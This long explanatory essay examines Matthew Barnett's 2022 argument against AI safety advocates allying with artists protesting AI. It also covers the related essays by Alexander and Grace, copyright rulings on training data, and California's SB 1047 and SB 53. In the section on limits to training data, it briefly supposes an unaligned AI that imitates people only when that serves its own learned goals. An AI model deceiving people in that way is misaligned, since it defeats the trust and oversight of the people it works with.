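# "Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites": should AI safety advocates ally with other critics of AI?

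## Who wrote the post, and what question was it answering?

"Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites" is a blog post that Matthew Barnett wrote in December 2022, when professional artists were protesting against AI image generators. Some people who feared that a future AI could kill everyone wondered whether they should join the protest, since whatever slowed one kind of AI might slow the rest. Barnett advised caution. The question of whether such groups should ally still comes up, because people want AI restrained for reasons that have little to do with one another (jobs, art, the environment, extinction).

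AI safety advocates are people whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They often speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They also distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more, from alignment work, which tries to make a system pursue what its makers or users intend. Many of them think alignment is far behind, and delay appeals to them mainly because slower capabilities work would leave more time for alignment to catch up.

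### The artists' protest

ArtStation is a website where game and film artists show their portfolios. On 9 December 2022, the artist Dan Eder complained on Twitter that its main page was featuring AI art, according to Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest*. The protest began on 13 December. The illustrator Nicholas Kole had seen a colleague post a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", and he posted the same image to stop it slipping down the page. He then invited others on Twitter to do the same, as he told Vice for *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022). Within a week, users had uploaded the image thousands of times. Moderators removed copies, and users responded by posting more, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

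Much of the anger was about training data. Companies had trained their image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures, which they gathered from the web without asking the people who made them. Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban AI images, and others wanted it at least to require labels. The site declined to ban AI images, but by 16 December it had added a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to keep their work out of AI systems. Artists had to tag each work separately, and anything untagged stayed available by default.

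The same month, the Concept Art Association, which represents artists working in entertainment, began raising money to take the complaint to Washington. Its appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, had a goal of $270,000, including $187,500 for one full-time lobbyist for one year. More than 5,000 donors eventually gave $285,560. The organisers wrote "We are not anti-tech", and most of what they wanted concerned consent and pay. They wanted companies to train image models only on public-domain or properly purchased pictures, remove existing artists' work from current models, and pay any artist who opted in. The Association also suggested a legal limit on how much of the creative workforce AI could make up. Nothing in the appeal concerned extinction, but one item involved the open release of models, which AI safety advocates also argue about. The Association wanted governments to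 hold Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, accountable for releasing models openly without protections for the public.

The money paid for a lobbyist who, by the Concept Art Association's own account, got the group meetings with many congressional offices, the Copyright Office and the Federal Trade Commission. After one of those meetings, Representative Ted Lieu wrote a place for creators into his bill for a national AI commission. In July 2023 a board member, Karla Ortiz, testified before the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property, where Ortiz (2023) asked for opt-in consent and full transparency about training data. It is hard to tell from a fundraising page how much of this the lobbyist caused. Donors' enthusiasm also faded, and the association's second-year appeal raised $41,930 towards a goal of about $272,000. Still, anyone who wanted to ally with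 the artists in December 2022 could support a specific campaign with a budget and a list of demands.

### Barnett's post

According to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, Barnett previously worked as a data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus, a script writer for the video channel Rational Animations and a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He published the post on 26 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety advocates write. The same text is on the EA Forum, the equivalent site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

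Barnett (2022) began *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* with the ArtStation protest and the plan to hire a lobbyist. He disagreed with the artists because he thought almost free, personalised entertainment would be worth a great deal, and he expected most LessWrong readers to agree with him. But he was troubled by a view he had heard from friends, that AI safety advocates should side with the artists anyway because it would slow AI down. He objected to helping the artists pass their particular policies on the ground that these were "better than nothing", since he thought such rules would be poorly targeted at the real danger and hard to replace later. He did not object to people who only said that they too favoured delay, for their own reasons.

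He used "neo-luddite" for people who oppose AI because it threatens livelihoods or ways of life. The term recalls the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and some of the people it covers dislike it. A commenter, c.trout, objected that it suggests a blanket fear of technology, but said they would happily accept the label in a better sense.

Barnett changed the title "(back)" to the "slightly against" version after criticism from David Manheim, another commenter. Manheim complained that a maxim of the form "don't ally with X on topic Y" is too abstract to guide any actual decision, and that the post encouraged people to condemn "collaboration with the enemy" without criteria for when collaboration is bad. Barnett conceded that he had been vague and said the new title better matched his mixed feelings. He denied that he wanted anyone to refuse to work with neo-luddites,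 and gave one concrete case of something he would not endorse, which was funding the artists' lobbyist. Manheim agreed that donating to the Concept Art Association would not be effective, but the two still differed over whether a general warning was useful.

### Alexander's "fossil fuel community"

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten did not write the post, but he wrote about the same subject in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" in August 2022. His essay explains why an alliance against AI companies seemed such a departure.

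Readers kept asking Alexander why the AI safety movement did not treat AI companies as opponents, the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He asked them to picture a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety was like that. Shane Legg, an early believer in the danger of AI, had co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI's founders had presented it as a protection against dangerous AI. When some of its safety researchers left to start Anthropic, most of the $580 million they raised came from people in or near the AI safety movement.

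His main answer was that a campaign of shame would work best on people capable of feeling shame, and in 2022 he thought these were the people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He framed the choice as one between OpenAI building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He said the dates were invented and admitted that the argument depends on them. If the gap were thirty years, the extra time might be worth more than having a more careful company build it.

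Government regulation could bind the careless firms too, but American law does not apply in China, so Alexander added a third possibility, that China gets there in 2048. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach. When he said so to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. Safety advocates also risked losing the support of the companies, which paid for safety teams and let them work on the newest models. Ordinary AI researchers, whom the field needed as recruits, might come to see AI safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

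The idea of a broad coalition gets only a couple of sentences in the essay. Alexander thought things might get strange enough that a constituency for slowing AI would form, and that AI safety advocates could join it alongside campaigners for algorithmic fairness, anti-tech conservatives, organised labour and civil libertarians opposed to surveillance. A few lines later he noted that privacy advocates were already asking who owns the data that AI learns from, and that rules about data could slow research without a direct attack on the companies. Four months later the artists were asking for similar rules. Alexander left the matter open in 2022 and began to favour coalitions only in 2024.

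A writer for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explained the friendliness between the two camps differently. Safety researchers and capabilities researchers both want a technological utopia reached through artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human abilities), and they differ mainly over how hard alignment will be. Most environmentalists do not think the future needs fossil fuels, so the closer parallel to AI safety is the minority who try to make coal and oil cleaner. Barnett's expectation that his readers would put a richer world above illustrators' incomes fits this explanation well. If it is right, people with those priorities will find a movement of angry illustrators an odd partner, whatever the tactical case for an alliance.

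### Grace's case for considering delay

Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, published a long answer to this way of thinking on 22 December 2022, four days before Barnett's post. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, counted three things as slowing down:

- lowering the general speed of AI progress, as a fall in funding would;
- moving effort from work that leads more directly to danger into other work;
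- halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

The definition is deliberately wide. She thought people heard "slow down AI" and imagined either terrorism or a utopian world treaty, when it could also mean persuading researchers to change projects, agreeing on precautions between laboratories or limiting the supply of computing power.

Her chief complaint was that AI safety advocates had dismissed all this without much thought. They had spent about fifteen years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they treated coordinating a lot of people as plainly impossible. She pointed out that societies quite often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was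 killing about 500,000 people a year. She concluded that she could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but leaned towards yes.

Against Alexander's argument from races, Grace used a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. That is an ordinary arms race, and building always pays. Then she added the possibility that, if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. Her rules give one player these payoffs:

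| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

When the chance of destruction, *p*, is 100 per cent, nobody should build. At 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each side expects it of the other. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which beats restraint only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player is going to build anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back means a certain loss of ten, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent.

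Grace said she made the numbers up, and her argument doesn't depend on the exact values of 45 and 90. The game shows that "someone else will build it" does not settle whether to race, because the answer changes with the level of danger. But it assumes that both players agree on that level. Facebook, as Alexander describes it, thinks the danger is close to zero, so it would build regardless. Grace would try to persuade such a player, which she thought was easier than her colleagues did. She noted that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent.

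Two of Grace's other replies raise Barnett's question. Alexander had worried that agitating for delay would betray friends in the companies. Grace answered that asking for caution wouldn't violate researchers' rights, because they have no right to endanger the world, and that many people outside the AI safety community also have a stake in the matter and could do the asking. She also thought that people could obstruct AI without understanding it well. Ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, so she thought even badly aimed efforts would probably slow AI on balance.

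Grace did not propose an alliance with artists, but a reader who accepted both replies could easily conclude that the ArtStation protesters were the right people to support, since they were outsiders with a stake in the issue and a blunt way of acting on it. Barnett knew her argument well (she thanked him among those who had discussed it with her or encouraged her) and wrote that he sympathised with much of it. But he could not accept the second reply, that poor aim hardly matters.

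### What Barnett did next

In March 2023 some 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of AI systems, and in September the EA Forum held a written debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Barnett and Manheim both took part. Barnett was unsure about a short pause and argued against an indefinite one. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal limits, with no fixed end, that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He warned that temporary bans can become permanent, and cited Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a phase-out. He reasoned that as computing gets cheaper, more and more people could train a powerful AI in defiance of a ban, so enforcing the ban for decades would probably require a worldwide police state. He also returned to the subject of allies, arguing that people afraid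 for their jobs might hijack a pause that AI safety advocates had meant to be brief.

The contributions listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* include Alexander's summing-up, *Pause For Thought*, dated 10 October. In it, Alexander (2023) passed on an argument from supporters of regulation that is close to Grace's second reply. They say that regulation fails in a predictable direction, in that it usually does stop the bad things but stops good things along with them.

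Barnett later moved further from the advocates of delay. In April 2024, in his running thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation, and said he spent a significant amount of his time arguing against the case for AI risk. His 2022 post was more sympathetic to delay. In it, he granted that delay is good if nothing else changes, and that backing poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI were less than five years away.

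A year later Barnett co-founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who came from Epoch AI, which Barnett had already left. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, dated 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said the company would produce the simulated workplaces, tests and training data needed for "the full automation of the economy". They estimated the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total of the world's wages. Mechanize describes its product as graded tasks that the leading AI laboratories use to train or test their models. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore replied "You are a traitor" to Besiroglu's announcement. Elmore had argued for public advocacy in the 2023 debate and by then ran the campaign group PauseAI US.

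## Why did Barnett advise against the alliance, and do his reasons hold?

AI development has several inputs, chiefly computing power (compute), data and better algorithms. If a law blocks one of them, developers carry on with the others. A restriction therefore affects what kind of AI they build as well as when they build it, and some kinds may be easier to align than others. Barnett agreed that if restrictions affected only the speed of progress, as people who want to slow AI down often assume, almost any slowdown would be good, because it would leave more time to reflect, debate and experiment. Since they also affect the kind of AI, he wanted restrictions that favour differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

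Barnett argued that artists want to protect their incomes and their control over their work, so the rules they ask for would hold back the dangerous parts of AI only by coincidence. Poor rules may also last, because a system of regulation is hard to replace once lawmakers have set it up. Limits on training data might make alignment harder by depriving researchers of useful material. He also mentioned overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump when it ends, but said this was not his main worry. These objections don't apply to someone who merely tells the artists "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason".

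Barnett's point about inputs is hard to dispute, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. Even if restrictions affect what kind of AI companies build, he would need a further argument to show which restrictions affect it for the better, and his post gives no example of a limit that would make AI easier to align. If nobody can tell whether a rule makes alignment easier or harder, the delay it causes still counts in its favour.

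### Can allies keep separate programmes?

In a comment on Barnett's post, Stephen Casper objected that working with the artists for a specific purpose is different from adopting their agenda, and that he knew of no one who had advocated adopting it. Lauro Langosco agreed with Barnett that it would be bad to take on whatever other groups proposed, but said that partners in a successful alliance would look for the interests they share and push for those.

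Barnett was thinking of friends who seemed willing to help the artists pass their policies, so he was probably arguing against a view that some people held. Still, his objection mostly doesn't apply to the kind of alliance Langosco described. The difficulty with that kind is practical, because the partners need a shared goal to push for. The Concept Art Association's list had one likely candidate, its complaint about Stability AI's open releases.

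Jaime Sevilla went through the policies he expected the artists to support. He thought mandatory labels on AI-made content were slightly good for safety, and noted that AI safety advocates had asked for them before. He was agnostic about denying copyright to AI-generated images, requiring opt-in consent for training data, and pressing social media sites to show AI content to fewer people. He said he was confused overall, but was sure that people should judge specific policies and not the anti-AI-art movement as a whole. His reply is probably the most useful, because he keeps Barnett's concern about targeting but drops his general warning against an alliance. It also suggests that there was little common ground in 2022, since Sevilla could mildly support only one of the four policies.

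Barnett also suggested that copyright rules meant to slow AI could end up improving its training data. He argued that hardly anyone was selling curated training data because copyright in it was very hard to enforce. If the law made enforcement easier, companies would have more reason to assemble large, good datasets.

Casper expected strict intellectual property law for image generators to slow riskier AI by hindering research that might feed into more general systems, cutting off revenue for companies that are pushing AI forward, and setting precedents that courts could reuse against other kinds of AI. He did not estimate the size of these effects, and the revenue effect depends on how much of a leading company's income comes from image generation. The point about precedent matters more here, because Casper was counting on legal rules being hard to undo, which is what Barnett feared. Whether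 that lock-in is harmful depends on whether the rule is good, so lock-in alone is no argument against the alliance. Casper also had a separate reason to restrain image generators, since people can use them to make deepfakes for harassment and blackmail.

A commenter called Dzoldzaya doubted that AI safety advocates could choose among regulations. At best they would be one of several groups at the negotiations, all wanting different things. They would probably be a smaller group than the growing number of unemployed creatives, though they might be more professional. Dzoldzaya thought it foolish to expect near-optimal rules at the first attempt, and wanted safety advocates to endorse any regulation that was better than nothing, once they had taken into account the risk of a bad regime. That condition leaves room for much of Barnett's argument, because he thought people forget about lock-in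 when they call a rule better than nothing. But Dzoldzaya was surely right that a small group can rarely choose an ideal rule over a flawed one; its usual options are to improve the flawed rule, oppose it or stay out.

### Would limits on data make alignment harder?

Barnett's example was a copyright overhaul that would let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. He imagined that talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, because copyrights from that time have expired. His more serious point was that data determines which of many possible programs a model becomes. He did not want a law written for other purposes to arbitrarily rule out some of those programs before anyone knows which data will be useful.

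Quintin Pope gave a specific reason for this worry. He thought the best hopes for alignment start with imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy human behaviour from examples. He argued that broad limits on human-made training data would make the imitation less robust and more likely to miss the subtler parts of human values. He also thought the limits might be unfair to people whose data was excluded, because their values would have no influence on the first transformative AI systems (those powerful enough to change the whole of society).

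Others doubted that the artists' rules would affect the data that matters for alignment. Sevilla thought the most useful data was things like scores and direct feedback, which are unlikely to be public. Langosco agreed that a ban on collecting chatbot users' data for further training might be bad, but did not expect digital artists to lobby for one. The commenter c.trout pointed out that the artists wanted consent or payment, much as musicians already had, and that nobody was talking about barring ordinary web text. Stricter music copyright had probably made Dance Diffusion, a music generator, harder to build, but c.trout admitted that it wasn't clear how anyone would tell whether it was less aligned than Stable Diffusion.

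Casper objected more generally that a limit on data may well make some alignment research harder, but that this matters only if it hurts alignment more than capabilities. He asked for a concrete story in which it would. Pope's comment comes closest to one, but it lacks a step: companies could make up the lost capability in another way, such as with more compute, but could not recover the lost information about human values. That is possible, but Pope did not argue for it.

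Vanessa Kosoy thought current algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence but might still produce it by brute force, much as evolution produced human minds without having a mind itself. The resulting system could learn its own goals and imitate people only when that serves those goals. Brute force needs a lot of data and compute, so on her view limiting either looks like a promising safeguard. If Pope is right about imitation, though, the same restriction is harmful.

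She went on to compare the resources that three kinds of transformative AI would need:

- unaligned AI made with something like today's methods;
- aligned AI made with all the key algorithms;
- unaligned AI made with the key algorithms and no attempt at alignment.

Skipping alignment takes fewer resources than doing it, so the last kind needs the least. Kosoy guessed that today's methods need the most. Suppose the amounts are 100, 30 and 10 units. These numbers are invented, and only their order comes from her.

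| Cap on resources | Unaligned AI, today's methods (needs 100) | Aligned AI (needs 30) | Unaligned AI, better methods (needs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 50 | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| 20 | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A cap of 50 prevents brute force and still allows aligned AI, although a careless developer with the better algorithms could build unaligned AI. A cap of 20 is stricter but much worse, because it allows only unaligned transformative AI. A cap of 5 prevents both kinds and gives people more time. But if regulators then raise the cap gradually, it passes through the range from 10 to 30, where developers can build unaligned AI but not aligned AI. On these numbers, regulators should go straight from 5 to 50, which is the kind of sudden increase that people who worry about overhang want to avoid.

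So Barnett was right that a restriction can slow AI and still make things worse. But nobody knows how many resources aligned AI and brute force would each need, or even which would need more. If aligned AI needed 150 units, every cap that blocked brute force would block aligned AI as well. Kosoy saw reasons to expect aligned AI to need more and reasons to expect it to need less. Safeguards might take a lot of extra resources, but sound theory should make an AI more capable as well as safer, and a capable AI could perhaps work out what people value from modest data. Compute and data are also separate resources, so limiting one might help while limiting the other did harm. She thought most restrictions on both could very well be good on balance, but called her overall conclusion uncertain. That uncertainty is mainly a reason for safety advocates to find out more about a data rule before they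 spend money on it, rather than a case against allying with the artists.

### What the courts have done about training data

Barnett's scenario began with Congress overhauling copyright law. Casper did not think this would happen, and so far disputes over training data have mostly been fought in court under existing law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted 113 suits by 23 May in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

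The main question is fair use, the American rule that lets people copy copyrighted work without permission for some purposes. Ohio State University Libraries compared three early AI rulings and found that all of them depended heavily on whether the copying served a new purpose and how it affected the market for the original.

AI companies did fairly well in the two rulings on language models in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic could lawfully train its chatbot on copyrighted books, but that it had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled, and in July 2026 a judge approved a deal under which it will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). In the other case, authors sued Meta. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), the judge thought such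 training was usually not fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly.

The clearest defeat for a company that trained an AI on protected work came in September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence had built a tool that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, many of which used questions drawn from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that this was not fair use, since Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She noted that Ross's tool only returned existing text and created nothing new.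 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case. Copyright lawyers still expected other litigants to test its reasoning almost at once. Casper had hoped for this kind of reuse of precedent, but it is too early to say whether it will work.

Larger cases are still open. Before the Ross appeal, the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours the companies (*AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation*, 2026). A judge in California has since appeared open to Anthropic's fair-use defence over song lyrics at one hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) and called its arguments "slippery" at another (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In New York, Judge Sidney Stein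 has yet to rule on a group of suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft.

None of this is close to a rule that companies may train only on public-domain work. Barnett's prediction depended on a change in the law that hasn't happened, so events haven't refuted it, but they make the danger look more remote than his post suggested. A sweeping defeat for OpenAI would make it more likely. Even then, companies could presumably buy licences, and one brief in the New York case argues that licences for AI training are workable. The public domain is also less dated than Barnett portrayed it. Ross, for example, had about ten million copyright-free court opinions to draw on.

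Barnett's worry about poor targeting has held up better. Two commenters warned in 2022 that restrictions would burden the more responsible developers most, and one of them, Chris Leong, was thinking of copyright in particular. In the June 2025 cases, Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety researchers founded, ended up paying $1.5 billion. Meta, whose Facebook was the careless competitor in Alexander's essay, won on fair use, though it still faces a trial on other issues. The outcomes differed because of piracy in Anthropic's case and weak lawyering by the plaintiffs in Meta's, not because of how safe either company's AI was. A safety advocate who had backed copyright suits to slow AI would have had no say in either factor.

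The suits also divide people who might otherwise join a coalition. Alexander once imagined organised labour and civil libertarians in the same alliance, but on copyright they are opponents. The judge in New York accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists who took which side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds and PEN America backed the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and the American Library Association backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

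The courts have gone a little further in compensating creators than Barnett thought anyone could. When a commenter said that AI companies owed artists for their work, he agreed in theory that people harmed by useful innovation should be compensated, but he saw no way to do it that was fair and hard to abuse, and he asked for suggestions. The Anthropic settlement shows that very large numbers of claimants can be paid through the courts, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 per cent of the books it covers. But it compensates them for piracy, so it is not a model for paying an illustrator whose pictures a company copied lawfully and who then lost clients.

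### If very powerful AI was less than five years away

Barnett's exception for short timelines covers very powerful AI that arrives within five years of his post, or before late December 2027. He was a bit more optimistic about the time left. But he never said how likely such an early arrival had to be for the exception to apply, or exactly what would count as very powerful, so the post gives no clear way to tell whether it applies. For someone deciding today, the five years would run to the end of 2031, so the exception could apply now even if it did not in 2022.

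Even if the timeline is short, it is not clear that this should change anyone's mind about allying with the artists. Barnett advised waiting because a longer timeline would bring other chances to regulate AI openly over extinction risk. The first big chance came three months later, with the open letter of March 2023, so safety advocates had an alternative even on a short timeline. A short timeline does weaken the argument from lock-in, since there would be little time to replace a bad rule anyway. But it doesn't weaken the worry about alignment data, because researchers would have to do their most urgent work under the bad rule.

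Copyright litigation has also been slow. The artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies is still undecided on the main questions. In September 2026 the judge granted the artists' request for a longer schedule, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). That hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, three months before Barnett's five years end.

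## What is the case for a broad coalition, and on what terms?

Agreeing with the artists in public and paying for their lobbyist are both alliances, but they commit a safety advocate to very different things. In the loosest kind of alliance, groups march or sign a letter together behind one shared demand, and each keeps its own reasons for making it. Groups can also trade support, so that each backs a package that includes some policies it would never have asked for. Or one group can pay for the other's campaign and let the other decide what to ask for.

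### Paying for the artists' lawsuits

In September 2023, during the EA Forum's debate on an AI pause, Remmelt Ellen argued for funding artists and writers to enforce existing laws. He had drafted a plan for a funder to do this because he did not want to wait a year or two for new laws. He thought AI companies had broken copyright and privacy law by gathering training data from the web. American creatives had filed six class actions by then, but nobody had sued in the European Union, where Ellen thought the case was stronger. A 2019 EU directive permits some text and data mining, but it keeps an older condition that such exceptions must not unreasonably harm rights holders' interests. If the project worked, Ellen hoped to repeat it with employment, product safety and environmental law, to restrict AI companies' use of workers and computing power as well as data.

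He preferred lawsuits because companies can lobby to water down a bill, but in court they can only try not to lose. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. He also hoped that giving money without conditions would calm the feud between AI safety advocates and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms AI already causes. The ethics researchers had been helping creatives but had little money for it.

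A commenter defended the plan with a story about a proposed coal plant. The neighbours are suing because it would spoil their view. They don't care about carbon and would be content if the company built it somewhere else. An environmental group would still be foolish not to help them, since delay and expense might stop the project altogether.

The comparison makes the plan look a little better than it is. Neighbours who win at least keep a plant off that site, but artists can win without stopping any models. Another commenter pointed out that fair royalties might satisfy most creatives but wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction. Ellen answered that creatives want companies to ask for consent, and that the ones he talked to wanted no large models reproducing their work at all. That may be true, but large lawsuits often end in a settlement. In the Anthropic case, the authors got money and the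 company kept building models.

Another commenter offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months, but the artists' main class action has already run far longer. Someone else thought nuisance suits would turn sympathetic people inside the companies against safety advocates. Ellen replied that years of good relations had mostly helped the companies grow. He accepted that a lost case can set a damaging precedent, and said this was why he wanted to prepare the European one carefully. Of the three kinds of alliance, funding seems the hardest to justify, because the safety advocates would pay but have no say in the settlement.

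### SB 1047

In 2024 AI safety advocates won the support of performers and unions for SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, without paying for anyone's campaign. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which does research and lobbying; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive organisation that wants the benefits of AI to reach more people.

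According to the California Legislature (2025), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks under outside audit. It would have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a state board to oversee developers. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The cluster was Economic Security Project Action's idea, so the bill was already a small package of safety rules and another group's proposal.

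SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024 to ask him to sign SB 1047. The union cited members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, and called the bill "a measured first step", according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, also supported the bill, as did the National Organization for Women, whose president saw it as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Two weeks later, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed their own letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They thanked Newsom for having just signed bills to protect actors' digital likenesses, and wrote that SB 1047 was "about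 protecting everyone".

The artists supported a rule that safety advocates had designed, which was the reverse of what Barnett had feared. The artists pursued their own grievances through separate bills, and SB 1047 remained focused on catastrophes.

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 to 1 (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Opposition had grown by the final votes in August, but the Assembly still approved it by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Its opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. After some amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

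Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander, who had spoken to anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, thought this was a pretext. He suspected that Newsom owed favours to rich technology donors, some of whom had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. Whatever his motive, support from unions, film stars and most voters did not prevent the veto. Newsom may also have risked little of the actors' goodwill, because he had already signed the bills they needed most.

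### A "popular front" or a smaller bill

After the veto of SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" to campaign for one large bill. The bill would combine SB 1047 with measures addressing the concerns of unions, actors, AI ethicists and opponents of disinformation.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had opposed SB 1047, hoped safety advocates would not join a broad coalition. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball (2024) said that the actors who backed the bill knew little about catastrophic risk and that some of them dismissed it. He thought they would support anything that hurt AI. If safety advocates relied on such people, their movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that this might work. But he regarded most safety advocates as fellow believers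 in technology and did not want to lose them. He also feared the laws that such a coalition would pass. Firms that want contracts with California already have to document all their uses of generative AI, and he expected similar rules to spread to every industry.

Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits of the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, and transparency requirements for the companies. He bet that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

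Alexander replied in October 2024. In 2022 he had worried about losing the companies' goodwill, but several of them had now fought SB 1047, a bill that its authors considered mild. He wrote that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement", and reminded Ball that the United States had worked with unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis without giving up capitalism or democracy. He argued that safety advocates should compare what Ball's side and the socialists were offering, and take the better deal. He doubted that Ball had much to offer, because the sponsors had already weakened the bill a good deal and the companies had ignored the concessions. He thought Ball had to show that some opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

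But the left seemed friendlier than Alexander had expected. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had both covered SB 1047 sympathetically. He admitted that an effective altruist wrote the *Jacobin* article, which makes it weaker evidence that socialists had changed their minds, though the magazine still chose to print it. He thought socialists had sincerely believed that AI safety advocates were stooges of the technology companies, and that the fight over the bill had shown them otherwise.

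"Take the better deal" is sensible advice, but following it requires an honest estimate of the harm each deal could do later. The wartime alliance is a less reassuring example than Alexander suggested. America kept its principles, but the Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe for more than forty years afterwards. Barnett's fear of lock-in was similar, since a partner's gains can outlast the reason for the partnership. A large package also has a more immediate problem, which is that each item attracts opponents as well as allies. If Wiblin's bill had included strict copyright rules to please the actors, it would probably have driven away the civil libertarians and librarians who have since sided with OpenAI in court.

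### What SB 53 did for Ball's argument

California soon tried something close to Ball's suggestion. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, Wiener turned them into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law is much narrower:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and made public, but to the company's own standards |
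| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | Not banned |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Steps towards a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

Two of Ball's three pieces became law. Legislators removed the third, independent audits, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes.

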